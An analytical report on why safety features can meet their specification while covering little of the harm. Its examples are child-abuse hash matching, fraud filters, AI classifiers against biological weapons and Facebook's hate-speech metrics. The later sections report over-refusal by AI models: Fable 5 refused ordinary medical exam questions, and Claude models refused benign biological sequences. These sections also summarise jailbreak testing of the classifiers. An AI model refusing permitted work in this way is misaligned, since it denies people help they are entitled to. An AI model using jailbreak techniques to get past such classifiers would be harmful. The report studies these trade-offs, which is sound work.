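# Safety features that meet their specification yet cover little of the harm

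## What it means for a safeguard to meet its specification

Hash matching finds copies of known images of child sexual abuse among the pictures that people upload to online services. A computer reduces each upload to a short string of digits, called a hash, and looks for it in a database of hashes. Child protection organisations build the database from images that they have already confirmed as abuse. The method makes few mistakes, but it does nothing about abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet, or about an adult who grooms a child in a chat. Many safety features likewise meet their specification with a low error rate but leave most of the harm unaddressed, because the specification covers only a small part of it. The usual performance figures do not show this gap.

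### How hash matching works

*Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, gives a simplified example of how a computer fingerprints an image. The computer turns the image grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and averages the brightness within each square. Squares brighter than the average of all the squares get a 1, and the rest get a 0. The digits, read row by row, form the fingerprint, which in the paper's example is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. The real method, aHash, uses an eight-by-eight grid and so produces 64 digits.

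To compare two fingerprints, the computer counts the positions at which they differ. If the count stays within a chosen threshold, the two images match. The threshold allows for small changes, since resizing a picture, saving it in another format or adding a small logo alters few of the fingerprint's digits. Engineers call this perceptual hashing. In cryptographic hashing, by contrast, changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint, so only exact copies match.

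False matches are rare because a fingerprint of 64 binary digits has 2^64 possible values, about 18 quintillion. If the threshold allowed up to five differences, about 8.3 million of those values would match any given fingerprint. If unrelated images also produced their digits like coin tosses, a random upload would match that fingerprint about once in 2.2 trillion tries. Against a database of a million fingerprints, that is one false match in roughly 2.2 million uploads. Real collisions are more frequent than this, because many photographs share an arrangement such as bright sky over dark ground, and pictures with large blank backgrounds have little detail for the method to compare. Ofcom reproduces a pair of visibly different, unmanipulated pictures that have the same fingerprint.

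The same design prevents the method from recognising new images. This kind of fingerprint records where a picture is light and where it is dark, not what it shows. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, but two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. A photograph that an abuser took yesterday has a fingerprint, but the database has no entry near it. *Separating fact from fiction*, by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works against the spread of such images, describes the whole procedure as checking whether a number is in the database. Loosening the threshold would not help, because nearly all the extra matches would be harmless pictures with a similar pattern of light and shade. Before the method can act on a new image, somebody has to find it, confirm that it shows abuse, and add its fingerprint to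 the database.

### Specification, scope and conformance

In this report, a safeguard is any feature, filter, rule or process put in place to prevent or reduce a harm. Its specification is the written or implied statement of what it must do, for which cases and under which conditions. Its scope is the set of cases the specification requires it to handle. Conformance means that the safeguard does what its specification requires.

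Ofcom sets out a specification for hash matching in the consolidated draft of its code of practice for services on which users share content. It recommends the technique to services at high risk of carrying child abuse images if they have more than 700,000 monthly users in the United Kingdom or exist for storing and sharing files, and to large services at medium risk. These providers should check photographs, videos and other visual material that users share publicly against hashes from at least one organisation with expertise in identifying abuse images. The hashes should reflect the full range of what British criminal law prohibits, including indecent images that may show no sexual activity. Providers should set the threshold for a match to balance false alarms against misses, review that balance at least every six months, and keep a written record of their reasoning.

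A provider could do all of this, and so conform to the measure, without checking private messages or text. It is less clear whether new images are in scope. The stated aim is to assess whether public images are abuse material, which seems to cover every abuse image on the public part of the service, but the prescribed method can find only copies of images in the database. Since a provider could satisfy every clause without ever catching a new image, it seems right to define the scope by the method and treat new images as outside it. This choice matters a great deal, as a worked example shows.

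### Two figures that leave out the rest of the harm

Two figures usually describe how well a filter performs. Precision is the share of its actions that were correct. The detection rate, or recall, is the share it catches of the in-scope harm that passes through it. In a hypothetical example, a service runs all 100,000 images it receives in a week through a hash matcher.

| | Copy of an image in the database | Any other image |
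|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 198 | 2 |
| Filter lets it through | 22 | 99,778 |

The filter flagged 200 images, 198 of them correctly, so its precision is 99 percent. The week's uploads included 220 copies of known images, so its detection rate is 198/220, or 90 percent. Most engineers would call this a good filter. Low precision would put innocent users under suspicion of a grave crime, and a low detection rate would leave pictures of real victims circulating.

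Now suppose that 780 of the 99,778 images in the bottom right-hand cell show abuse that nobody has catalogued, and that in the same week 1,200 adults groom children in the service's chat without sending any images. The table does not include the chats, and it counts the 780 images as correct decisions because the specification requires the filter to pass any image that does not match the database. Precision is therefore still 198/200 and the detection rate is still 198/220. But there are now 2,200 harmful cases on the service, and the filter has caught 9 percent of them. With ten times as many grooming chats, that share would fall to about 1.5 percent, while precision and the detection rate would stay the same.

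If the specification instead required the filter to detect every abuse image, known or new, the same filter on the same uploads would have a detection rate of 198/1,000, or 19.8 percent, because the 780 new images would count as misses rather than correct passes. A detection rate therefore means little until one knows the scope of the specification, since whoever sets that scope also decides which omissions count as errors.

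Published figures tend to be narrow. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects data from companies that scanned for child abuse under a temporary EU rule. Google's hash matching flagged 1,834 items in 2024, and human reviewers did not confirm ten of them, which puts precision at about 99.5 percent. For PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, the report cites an estimate from testing of at most one false positive in 50 billion. There is no obvious reason to distrust these figures, but both measure only wrong flags. Neither covers the copies that got past the filter or abuse outside the database.

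### Verification, validation and Leveson's argument

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification requires the right thing. A standard example is an Airbus accident at Warsaw airport. According to *12.2 Safety requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, the inquiry found no errors in the program that controlled the brakes. The software had operated as specified, but the specification had not accounted for a rare situation that arose that day.

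Leveson (2021) argues in *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?* that software injures nobody on its own. It sends signals to machines and people, so safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings. A gun fired in an empty desert does no harm, but the same gun, just as reliable, is deadly in a crowded mall. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but it contributed to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it there. Testing can show that software is consistent with its requirements, and a formal proof can show that two mathematical models agree, but Leveson concludes that neither can show that the requirements are adequate. She recommends that engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and derive the requirements from those.

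The slides *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* take the same approach and list several ways "correct" software can be unsafe. The software may carry out an instruction that is dangerous in context, or do something that isn't in its requirements. The requirements may also omit a behaviour that safety depends on, and a filter that passes new abuse images fits this case most closely.

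Leveson also claims that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has examined involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This claim is weaker than it sounds. Hardly any set of requirements is complete, so an accident with both a coding error and a gap in the requirements would not count against it. Her cases also lean towards fields such as aviation, where builders test code heavily before anyone depends on it, and consumer apps probably have more plain malfunctions. But the logical part of the argument does not depend on the accident record, since comparing software with its specification will not reveal a case that the specification omits.

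The analogy with filters is limited, because braking software takes part in the accident, whereas a hash matcher does not cause the abuse it misses. In an aircraft, a single missing case can be fatal, so it makes sense to ask whether the specification is complete. A content filter's specification will never be complete, so it makes more sense to ask how much of the harm it leaves out. Validating that specification against a broader document, such as a company policy, does not answer this question. Leveson warns that moving the check to a higher level only shifts the problem, and a policy has its own gaps, so somebody eventually has to compare the specification with the harm.

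### Three ways for harm to get through

When harm gets past a safeguard, there are three quite different failures that might explain it.

A feature might not do what its specification says. For example, an engineer might set the matching threshold so tightly that the feature misses resized copies, or nobody might update the database. The remedy is to repair the feature.

A safety feature may work but rarely be used. Often this is because few people switch it on, but the law can have the same effect. The EU rule that allowed platforms and messaging services to scan voluntarily for abuse images lapsed on 3 April 2026 without a replacement, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). If a service stopped scanning that day, its filter would be as accurate as before but would catch nothing. Audits of safety features mostly look for these two kinds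 of failure.

Finally, the feature may work and run everywhere it should, but its specification may leave out most of the harm. Addressing the omitted harm requires a different specification or another safeguard, not better code or wider use. The rest of this report is about this kind of failure.

The social app Yubo looks for new abuse images and grooming as well as known images, so its figures give some idea of how much hash matching can miss. In 2023, according to the European Commission, Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU: 2 for sharing known abuse images, 938 for sharing new ones, and 6,780 for soliciting or sexually exploiting a child. A flawless hash matcher alone would have caught two of those accounts. These figures cover only the cases that one service caught, and a site built around storing pictures would presumably show a very different mix.

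A narrow specification is not necessarily a mistake. The Commission credits voluntary detection with taking millions of images and videos out of circulation, which spares victims some of the further harm of being seen. Broader detection can also be less accurate. Moderators took no action on 20 percent of the cases that Yubo's system flagged as grooming in 2023 and 13 percent in 2024, while about half a percent of flags from Google's hash matching were unconfirmed in 2024. The two companies measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect a system that judges conversations to make more errors than one that looks up a number.

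A specification can also become outdated as the harm it was written for changes. Between 2022 and 2024, reports of grooming in the EU to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, rose from 7,691 to 106,069, while the number of images, videos and other files in its EU reports fell from 5.24 million to 2.65 million. These figures are an uncertain guide to the abuse because they depend on what companies look for and choose to report. But a hash matcher that performed identically in all three years would not have detected grooming, the category in which reports were rising.

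British regulation has begun to move toward wider coverage. The 16 November 2026 update to Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) extends hash matching to more services and recommends that certain providers also use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. The new measures still have to go through Parliament.

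## How much of the total harm a safeguard removes

In the worked example, the hash matcher caught 9 percent of harmful cases. That figure is the product of three shares. Copies of known images made up 10 percent of the cases, the matcher checked all of those copies, and it caught 90 percent of them. Separating the shares shows why the matcher missed the other 91 percent, and the same method works for any safeguard.

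### The coverage formula

Start with all the harm that would occur in some period if the safeguard did not exist. The scope share is the part that falls within the specification. Reach is the part of the in-scope harm that occurs where the safeguard is present and switched on. The third factor is the detection rate, which takes the reached harm as its base. The product of the three is coverage, the share of all the harm that the safeguard catches:

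coverage = scope share × reach × detection rate

= (in-scope harm ÷ all harm) × (reached harm ÷ in-scope harm) × (caught harm ÷ reached harm)

= caught harm ÷ all harm

Multiplying these factors does not require the usual assumption that probabilities are independent, because each factor is a fraction of the harm left by the one before it, and the intermediate terms cancel.

It is easy to measure a safeguard's reach as a share of users when it should be a share of harm. Suppose 70 percent of a company's users have a filter switched on, and the company enters 70 percent as the reach. If the people most exposed to the harm are also the most likely to switch the filter off, perhaps only 30 percent of the in-scope harm happens on filtered accounts. Coverage is then less than half of what the company calculated.

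Catching a harm does not always prevent it, either. A moderator may delete a threatening message after its target has read it. So the harm that a safeguard removes, as a share of the original total, is:

harm removed = coverage × share of caught harm that the response averts − displacement

Displacement is harm that a safeguard causes to move outside its scope. For example, after a childhood vaccine suppressed the strains of pneumococcus it targeted, other strains became more common.

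For example, suppose 1,000 equally serious frauds would take place on a platform in a year. The platform's filter deals only with fake shops, which account for 200 of them (a factor of 0.20). It runs where 140 of those 200 frauds happen (0.70) and catches 133 of the 140 (0.95). Multiplying the three factors gives coverage of 13.3 percent. Some victims have already paid by the time the filter catches a fraud, so the platform's response averts only 80 percent of the harm from the frauds caught. The filter therefore removes 10.6 percent of the total harm, before accounting for any displacement. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

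| Change to the safeguard | Coverage | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Perfect detection | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Response averts all the harm it catches | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Filter runs everywhere | 19.0% | 15.2% |
| Scope share doubles to 0.40 | 26.6% | 21.3% |

No factor can exceed 1, so improving a factor that is already close to 1 adds little. Raising a detection rate from 0.95 to 1 increases the share of harm removed by about 5%, while raising a scope share from 0.20 to 1 could in principle increase it fivefold. Engineers who spend another year on detection here would be working on the factor with the least room for improvement.

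The last row is calculated as if the filter did as well on the new frauds as on fake shops, which is probably optimistic, since designers tend to start with the cases they know how to detect. But adding new frauds can be worthwhile even if they are hard to detect. With the same reach and response, catching one in twenty of another 200 frauds would remove as much harm as perfecting detection of the fake shops.

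Displacement can offset a good deal of this reduction. If fraudsters who lose their fake shops commit 30 extra frauds through private messages, the filter's net reduction falls from about 106 frauds to 76, or 7.6 percent of the total.

### Why precision is missing from the formula

The fraud filter catches the same 133 frauds whether it also blocks 7 honest shops (95 percent precision) or 1,197 (10 percent precision), so precision has no effect on coverage. But lower precision means more lost sales, more wasted reviewing time and more customers who leave, which limits how far a designer can widen the scope.

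Precision depends on how common the harm is as well as on the quality of the filter. If p is the share of cases that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the share of harmless cases that the filter wrongly flags, then:

precision = pD ÷ (pD + (1 − p)F)

Suppose the filter catches 95 percent of fraud and wrongly flags one harmless case in a thousand. If one shop in a hundred is fraudulent, the filter's precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually fraudulent, is about 91 percent. If the platform applies an equally good filter to private messages, of which one in 100,000 is fraudulent, precision drops to about 1 percent. Messages may still contain far more fraud than shops because people send so many of them, but a platform that requires 90 percent precision will have to leave them unfiltered.

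One could also count false alarms as harm and subtract them. That would mean deciding how many wrongly blocked shopkeepers are as bad as one defrauded customer, and the formula so far can't compare harms of different sizes.

### Older measures of the same kind

*Health service coverage and its evaluation* (Tanahashi, 1978) describes a similar chain in health care. It divides coverage into five stages: the people for whom a service is available, those who can get to it, those willing to use it, those who use it, and those who receive effective care. Each stage is measured as a share of the whole target population, so coverage cannot rise from one stage to the next, and the largest drop shows planners which stage to examine. Later researchers developed the idea into effective coverage, which combines how many of the people who need a service use it with the quality of the care they get.

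Dividing any of Tanahashi's stages by the one before it gives a factor like reach or the detection rate. Tanahashi's model has no equivalent of the scope share, because the planner chooses the target population at the start. A malaria programme that gave effective care to every malaria patient in a district would have 100 percent effective coverage, even if most fevers there had other causes.

Epidemiologists have two measures that differ in their base. Suppose a vaccine prevents 90 percent of cases among the people who receive it, and 70 percent of the population does. Where there would have been 100 cases there are now 37, of which 30 are among the unvaccinated and 7 among the vaccinated. The prevented fraction is 63 percent. In general it is p(1 − RR), where p is the share of people vaccinated and RR is their risk relative to everyone else's. Vaccinating the whole population would reduce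 the 37 cases to 10, so the preventable fraction of the remaining disease is 27/37, or 73 percent. (Textbooks differ somewhat in how they use the two names.)

Coverage resembles the prevented fraction, since both are measured against the harm that would have occurred without the safeguard. If the strains in the vaccine cause only a fifth of the disease, the prevented fraction falls to 12.6 percent, though efficacy would still be 90 percent in a trial that counted only those strains.

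The closest engineering measure is diagnostic coverage, used in functional safety standards such as IEC 61508, which applies to electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial plant. It is the rate of dangerous failures that a system's automatic self-tests detect, divided by the rate of all its dangerous failures. A self-test that finds 99 percent of memory faults provides only about 20 percent coverage if memory faults make up a fifth of the dangerous failures. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, treats anything below 60 percent as no coverage.

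However, the denominator includes only random hardware failures. Even though this measure was built to expose gaps, it leaves out the specification mistakes that Leveson warns about.

### Severity weights

So far every harmful event has counted equally. A severity weight sets how much one event counts relative to another. The formula is otherwise the same, but an evaluator adds up weights instead of counting events, so the scope share becomes the in-scope events' share of the total weight.

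The share of harm a safeguard removes can depend heavily on how each harm is weighted. Suppose a service would cause 10,000 minor harms in a year, each with a weight of 1, and has a 1 percent chance of causing a single catastrophe. A filter that always prevents the catastrophe, but none of the minor harms, covers about 0.0001 percent of the expected harmful events. If the catastrophe has a weight of 10 million, it adds 100,000 units of expected harm to the 10,000 from the minor harms, so the filter covers 91 percent of the total. If its weight is 100,000, it adds only 1,000 units, and the filter covers 9 percent.

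The weights also change which improvement matters most. Widening the scope was the obvious step in the fraud example. But if one of the harms is a catastrophe with a weight of 10 million, a filter for that catastrophe alone has a scope share of 0.91. With a reach of 0.70 and a detection rate of 0.95, it covers about 60 percent of the expected harm. Running it everywhere would add 26 percentage points, while extending it to all the minor harms, with the same reach and detection rate, would add 6.

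### What the filters against biological and chemical weapons cover

AI developers use this kind of reasoning when they build filters to stop their models from helping people make biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* for two versions of its Claude model, published on 1 September 2026, defines two thresholds of danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of a known type. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type. Both definitions require the potential for catastrophic harm, so they exclude a poisoning that kills one person, although other rules and the model's training may still address it.

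Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It offers the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with extra filters, and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with looser ones.

The wording of a threshold determines which dangers a company has to address. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, but it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic accepts in its August Risk Report that its models may give such groups significant help but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic applied its wider biology restrictions to Mythos 5.1 anyway, so the new definition did not narrow the filter in this case.

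The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the exchange between user and model and block it if it seems dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with synthesising the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

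Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of worrying biological research, some of which fell outside what its classifier was built to block. In two of them, scientists used Claude to design or redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and the classifier mostly let them. Anthropic says this was "by design", because the classifier is meant to keep novices from information that would help them make known weapons with catastrophic potential. The toxins were new, and the users were working scientists. In a third case, a user had Claude draft a grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifier did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

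The company gave Fable 5, released in 2026, a classifier that covers much more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that it blocked almost all biology at launch. An update on 7 August let through most everyday questions about health and education, but the classifier still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the toxin projects would probably trigger it. When it fires, a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead. In the formula, this response averts only the difference between what the two models could contribute to a weapon.

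OpenAI also treated the launch described in its *ChatGPT agent* as having High biological and chemical capability, which activated the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence of danger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests, those that could serve good or harmful ends, from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

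### Detection rates and false refusals

The best-known detection figure comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, which reports tests of jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to give answers its training should prevent. In the automated tests, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4 percent succeeded with the first classifiers added. The classifiers stopped about 95 percent of the attempts that got past the model's training, and those attempts are the correct base for measuring a second layer of defence. But this is a detection rate for test prompts, and the rate for real attempts to build a weapon could be higher or lower.

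For the 2026 successor, Anthropic instead reports how often testers found vulnerabilities. In 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability, or about 0.005 per thousand queries. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across many different questions. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares four designs by their rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, and the design Anthropic put into production had the lowest.

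This is good evidence that the new system is harder to break than the old one, but it isn't a detection rate, because one vulnerability might let through a single answer or thousands. The result also depends on who is looking for vulnerabilities. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded from the company's August report that Britain's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

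OpenAI's published jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra include biological requests, but they test the model without the classifiers that protect it in production. OpenAI chose prompts that had worked against its earlier models, and it warns that the results do not represent ordinary traffic. The tests are useful for comparing one model with the next, but they do not show how often the system that customers use detects harmful requests.

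False refusals are easier to measure because ordinary traffic supplies plenty of harmless questions. Anthropic's first classifiers raised the refusal rate on such questions by 0.38 percentage points, and their successors refused 0.05 percent of them, or one in 2,000, during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even at that lower rate, nearly all refusals could be mistaken. If one exchange in a million were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a filter that caught 95 percent of such attempts and wrongly refused one harmless exchange in 2,000 would block roughly 500 harmless exchanges for every real attempt it stopped. That ratio would be unworkable for a shop's fraud filter, but a company that gives enormous weight to preventing a pandemic may well accept it.

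An average over all traffic also hides which kinds of questions are refused most. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), an outside test from July, found that Fable 5 refused ordinary medical questions, including textbook cases of inherited metabolic disease and exam questions in anatomy and pharmacology. It did so far more often than the average Anthropic had reported, which was under 5 percent of sessions. The paper did not determine whether the biology classifier or some safeguard Anthropic had not described was responsible. The classifier is the likelier explanation, because Anthropic said in August that almost all biology had been blocked at launch.

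The August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rate from before or after the change. Switches would fall if the classifier made fewer false alarms or if it missed more of what it should catch, and an outsider can't tell from the 85 percent figure alone how much of each happened.

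Refusal rates can also differ widely between models from one developer. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models as screeners of biological sequences and recorded how often they refused to engage. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 percent of the toxin sequences and 37.6 percent of the benign ones. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 percent of the toxins and 6.6 percent of the benign sequences, and Haiku 4.5 refused none. If one sequence in a hundred were a toxin, about 10 percent of Opus 4.8's refusals would involve toxins, compared with about 2 percent of Sonnet 5's. Refusing a toxin may not count as a success here, because screening sequences is itself a safety measure. *BioFirewall* also notes that a refusal does not show that the model recognised the hazard.

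### When the filters were off

Neither kind of figure shows whether the filter is running. Some gaps in coverage are deliberate, and Anthropic planned from the start to exempt certain users from the classifiers' restrictions. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the company left its biological classifiers off by mistake for all traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody noticed for eleven months.

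Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors and staff had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reach is the share of total harm a safeguard removes, so leaving 133 million exchanges unfiltered may have lowered it very little. Anthropic worried that a gap this large made it more likely that there were others it did not know about. When nearly all the expected harm comes from one rare event, a single unfiltered channel could matter more than any plausible improvement in detection.

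### The case for a narrow scope

If a pandemic would be millions of times worse than an ordinary misuse of AI, a filter that only makes a pandemic less likely may be the most valuable safeguard a company has. Such a narrow filter is also easier to build and test. Known weapons are a limited subject, so experts can write fairly definite rules, and testers can concentrate on a small set of dangerous questions.

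The extra computation that classifiers require has become a weaker argument against them. The first classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model, and their successors add about 1 percent. False alarms remain a problem, and in biology better engineering can solve only part of it. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came out of research on the toxic components of snake venom. A researcher looking for a treatment and one looking for a weapon may send the same request, and Anthropic concludes that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". Its answer is to check who the users are and give trusted ones wider access, which shifts part of the task from the classifier to a different safeguard.

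Most of the misuse Anthropic describes does not involve biology. Its September report covers seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks and conventional weapons. In one case, intruders who used Claude broke into systems where an airline held tens of millions of passenger records. The company chose cases that were notable or new, so they don't show how much of the harm falls in each area, but even a perfect biological filter would have prevented none of the fraud. Anthropic has recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, which suggests that it also considered the earlier scope too narrow.

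### The objection that the weights are guesses

The argument for a narrow filter depends on the severity of a catastrophe multiplied by its probability, and nobody has observed either. According to thezvi's account of the August Risk Report, Anthropic assessed the danger from new biological weapons by estimating a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group tries to build one, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or it escapes. Multiplying these ranges gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group.

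The report treats a risk of 1 in 50 per decade as at the high end and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Both figures follow from the three ranges if there are ten such groups. thezvi thinks even 1 in 50 may be too low, arguing that states have often tried to build such weapons and that accidental releases have happened before.

The two totals differ by a factor of 400. In the example with 10,000 minor harms, a 100-fold difference moved the filter's share of expected harm from 9 to 91 percent. If a 400-fold range were centred on the point where the catastrophe and the minor harms contribute equally to expected harm, the filter's share could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent. That range doesn't account for disagreement about how bad the catastrophe would be or how much of the risk comes from AI.

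Tests of the models narrow this range only a little. Biology experts who tried to plan catastrophic attacks with an unrestricted version of Mythos 5.1 gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, and that the judgement on new weapons was "much less clear" than for previous models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to work with outside groups to develop new tests for the higher threshold, and to commission independent risk assessments. Better tests would measure more precisely what a model can do, but they would provide little evidence of how many people want to use it for mass killing.

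Giving every event a weight of 1 is also a choice of weights, and it treats a pandemic as no worse than a single fraud. A more useful approach is to work out how large a catastrophe's weight would have to be to change the decision. In the example, the catastrophe and the minor harms contribute equally when one catastrophe counts as much as a million minor harms. If the minor harm is the theft of 100 dollars, the break-even catastrophe costs 100 million dollars, and almost any estimate of a pandemic's cost is far higher. If the minor harm is a serious assault, the comparison is much closer, and the probability of the catastrophe then matters a great deal.

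## Which harm is counted: rule violations, reports or experiences

Coverage is the share of the total harm that a safeguard addresses. In the examples so far, that total had already been counted, but a real platform has to choose whether to count content that breaks its rules, incidents that users report, or bad experiences that people describe when a researcher asks. These totals can differ a hundredfold on the same service in the same week, so a safeguard may appear to cover nearly all the harm by one count and almost none by another.

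### Violations, reports and experiences

A rule violation is content that breaks the platform's current rules, whether or not anyone objects to it. Companies cannot have people read everything, so they estimate the number of violations from a sample that reviewers label. The count omits anything hurtful that the rules allow, including scam adverts that violate the intent of the rules but not their wording, and it changes whenever a company rewrites its rules.

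A reported harm is an incident that a user submits through the platform's reporting tool. This count omits harm to people who don't know about the tool, don't expect it to help, or can't find an option that fits. It also includes complaints about things that aren't very harmful. In *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, a post for Facebook, Kantor mentions users who report content from rival sports teams or spoilers for television shows.

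An experienced harm is an incident that a survey respondent says happened to them during a stated period. Counting these incidents can include harms that no rule mentions, but it omits people who have left the platform, people who ignore the survey, and people who never find out that somebody deceived them. The count also depends on respondents' memory and the wording of the question.

A death threat that its target reads and reports could appear in all three counts. A racist joke in a group whose members all enjoy it is a rule violation, but nobody will report it or describe it as a bad experience. A girl who sees photos of a party her friends kept secret from her has a bad experience, but the photos break no rule and she may see no point in reporting them.

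### Facebook's hate speech figures

In 2020, Facebook defined hate speech as a direct attack on people based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. It published two main figures on how well it dealt with these attacks.

The proactive rate is the share of content Facebook acted on that it found before a user reported it. For hate speech, this rate was 23.6 percent at the end of 2017 and, according to Kantor, about 95 percent in 2020. Rosen's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* put it at over 97 percent in 2021.

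Prevalence is the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook estimated it by having reviewers in different languages and regions check a sample of the content people had seen. Hate speech made up 0.10 to 0.11 percent of views from July to September 2020, and 0.05 percent by the time of Rosen's post.

ETCentric's *Facebook Said to Inflate AI Takedown Rates for Hate Speech* (2021) summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of leaked documents that contained much less flattering numbers. In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts that accounted for just 2 percent of views of rule-breaking hate speech. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20 percent in the short to medium term. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3 to 5 percent. The estimate for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement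 was 0.6 percent.

Facebook could have calculated both numbers correctly, because they have different denominators. Many readers took the difference between them as evidence that the 97 percent was false.

### How all three figures can be true

Suppose that users publish 1,000 hateful posts, all of which break the rules. Software finds and removes 40 of them before anyone complains, and moderators remove one more after a user reports it. The other 959 stay up. For simplicity, suppose that each of the 1,000 posts gets 100 views, and that the removed posts get theirs before removal. In the same period, people view content of all kinds 200 million times.

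| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 40 ÷ 41 posts | 97.6% |
| Prevalence | 100,000 ÷ 200 million views | 0.05% |
| Share of hateful views that went to posts the software removed | 4,000 ÷ 100,000 views | 4% |

Only the last figure resembles a detection rate. The proactive rate is the share of the content Facebook acted on that was found by software rather than users, so it leaves out the 959 posts that nobody acted on. If the software found 400 posts and users' reports led to the removal of ten, Facebook would catch ten times as much, but the proactive rate would still be 97.6 percent. If the company hid the reporting button and no reports came in, the rate would rise to 100 percent.

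The company acknowledges this limitation. Rosen wrote that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) adds that the rate can rise during a spam attack, when the software catches millions of copies of one link, and can fall if user reporting improves. The same page still calls the rate an indicator of how effectively Meta detects violations, and a casual reader would understand 97 percent that way.

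Prevalence measures only the harm that remains, so calculating coverage also requires an estimate of how much harm there would have been without the safeguard. A prevalence of 0.05 percent could mean that moderators had halved a prevalence of 0.10 percent, or that they had done nothing on a platform whose users posted little hate. The fall in prevalence between 2020 and 2021 is better evidence of coverage than the level is. Rosen credits a significant part of the fall to improved AI, which is plausible, but the earlier quarter also came just before an American presidential election, when people may have posted more abuse.

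### Meta's defence of prevalence

Facebook's spokesman responded that the leaked estimates counted only posts that AI removed. The company also ranks some suspect posts lower in people's feeds when they don't meet its bar for automatic removal, and it declines to recommend groups and pages that often break the rules. Rosen explains that Facebook sets this bar high because software easily mistakes a person who describes or condemns abuse for an abuser.

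This is a good reply to anyone who treats 3 to 5 percent as the whole effect of Facebook's safeguards. In the example, suppose the company demotes 500 of the 959 remaining posts, so each demoted post gets 50 views instead of 100. Hateful views fall from 100,000 to 75,000 and prevalence falls to about 0.038 percent, although the software still removes only 40 posts. A count of removals would leave out the 25,000 views that demotion prevented.

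Counting views also makes sense because one post may reach millions of people in an hour while another sits unread for years. Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air, and Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) argued that prevalence best answers the question "How safe is the platform?"

The comparison with air pollution also shows the flaw in that answer, because a low concentration of nitrogen dioxide does not show that the air is safe if it contains something else that nobody measures. Meta runs the platform and also decides which harms to measure. Rosen points out that outside experts broadly agreed with Facebook's approach to measurement, and that the company had committed to an independent audit. An audit could verify that Facebook calculates prevalence correctly, but it would not validate the decision to count only violations.

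Low prevalence can also add up to frequent exposure. Someone who looks at 300 posts a day sees 2,100 in a week, and at a prevalence of 0.05 percent, about one of them will be hateful. If hateful views were spread randomly among such users, about 65 percent would see at least one hateful post each week. In practice the views are probably concentrated among fewer people, some of whom see a great deal of hate, but prevalence would be the same in either case.

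### What Meta publishes now

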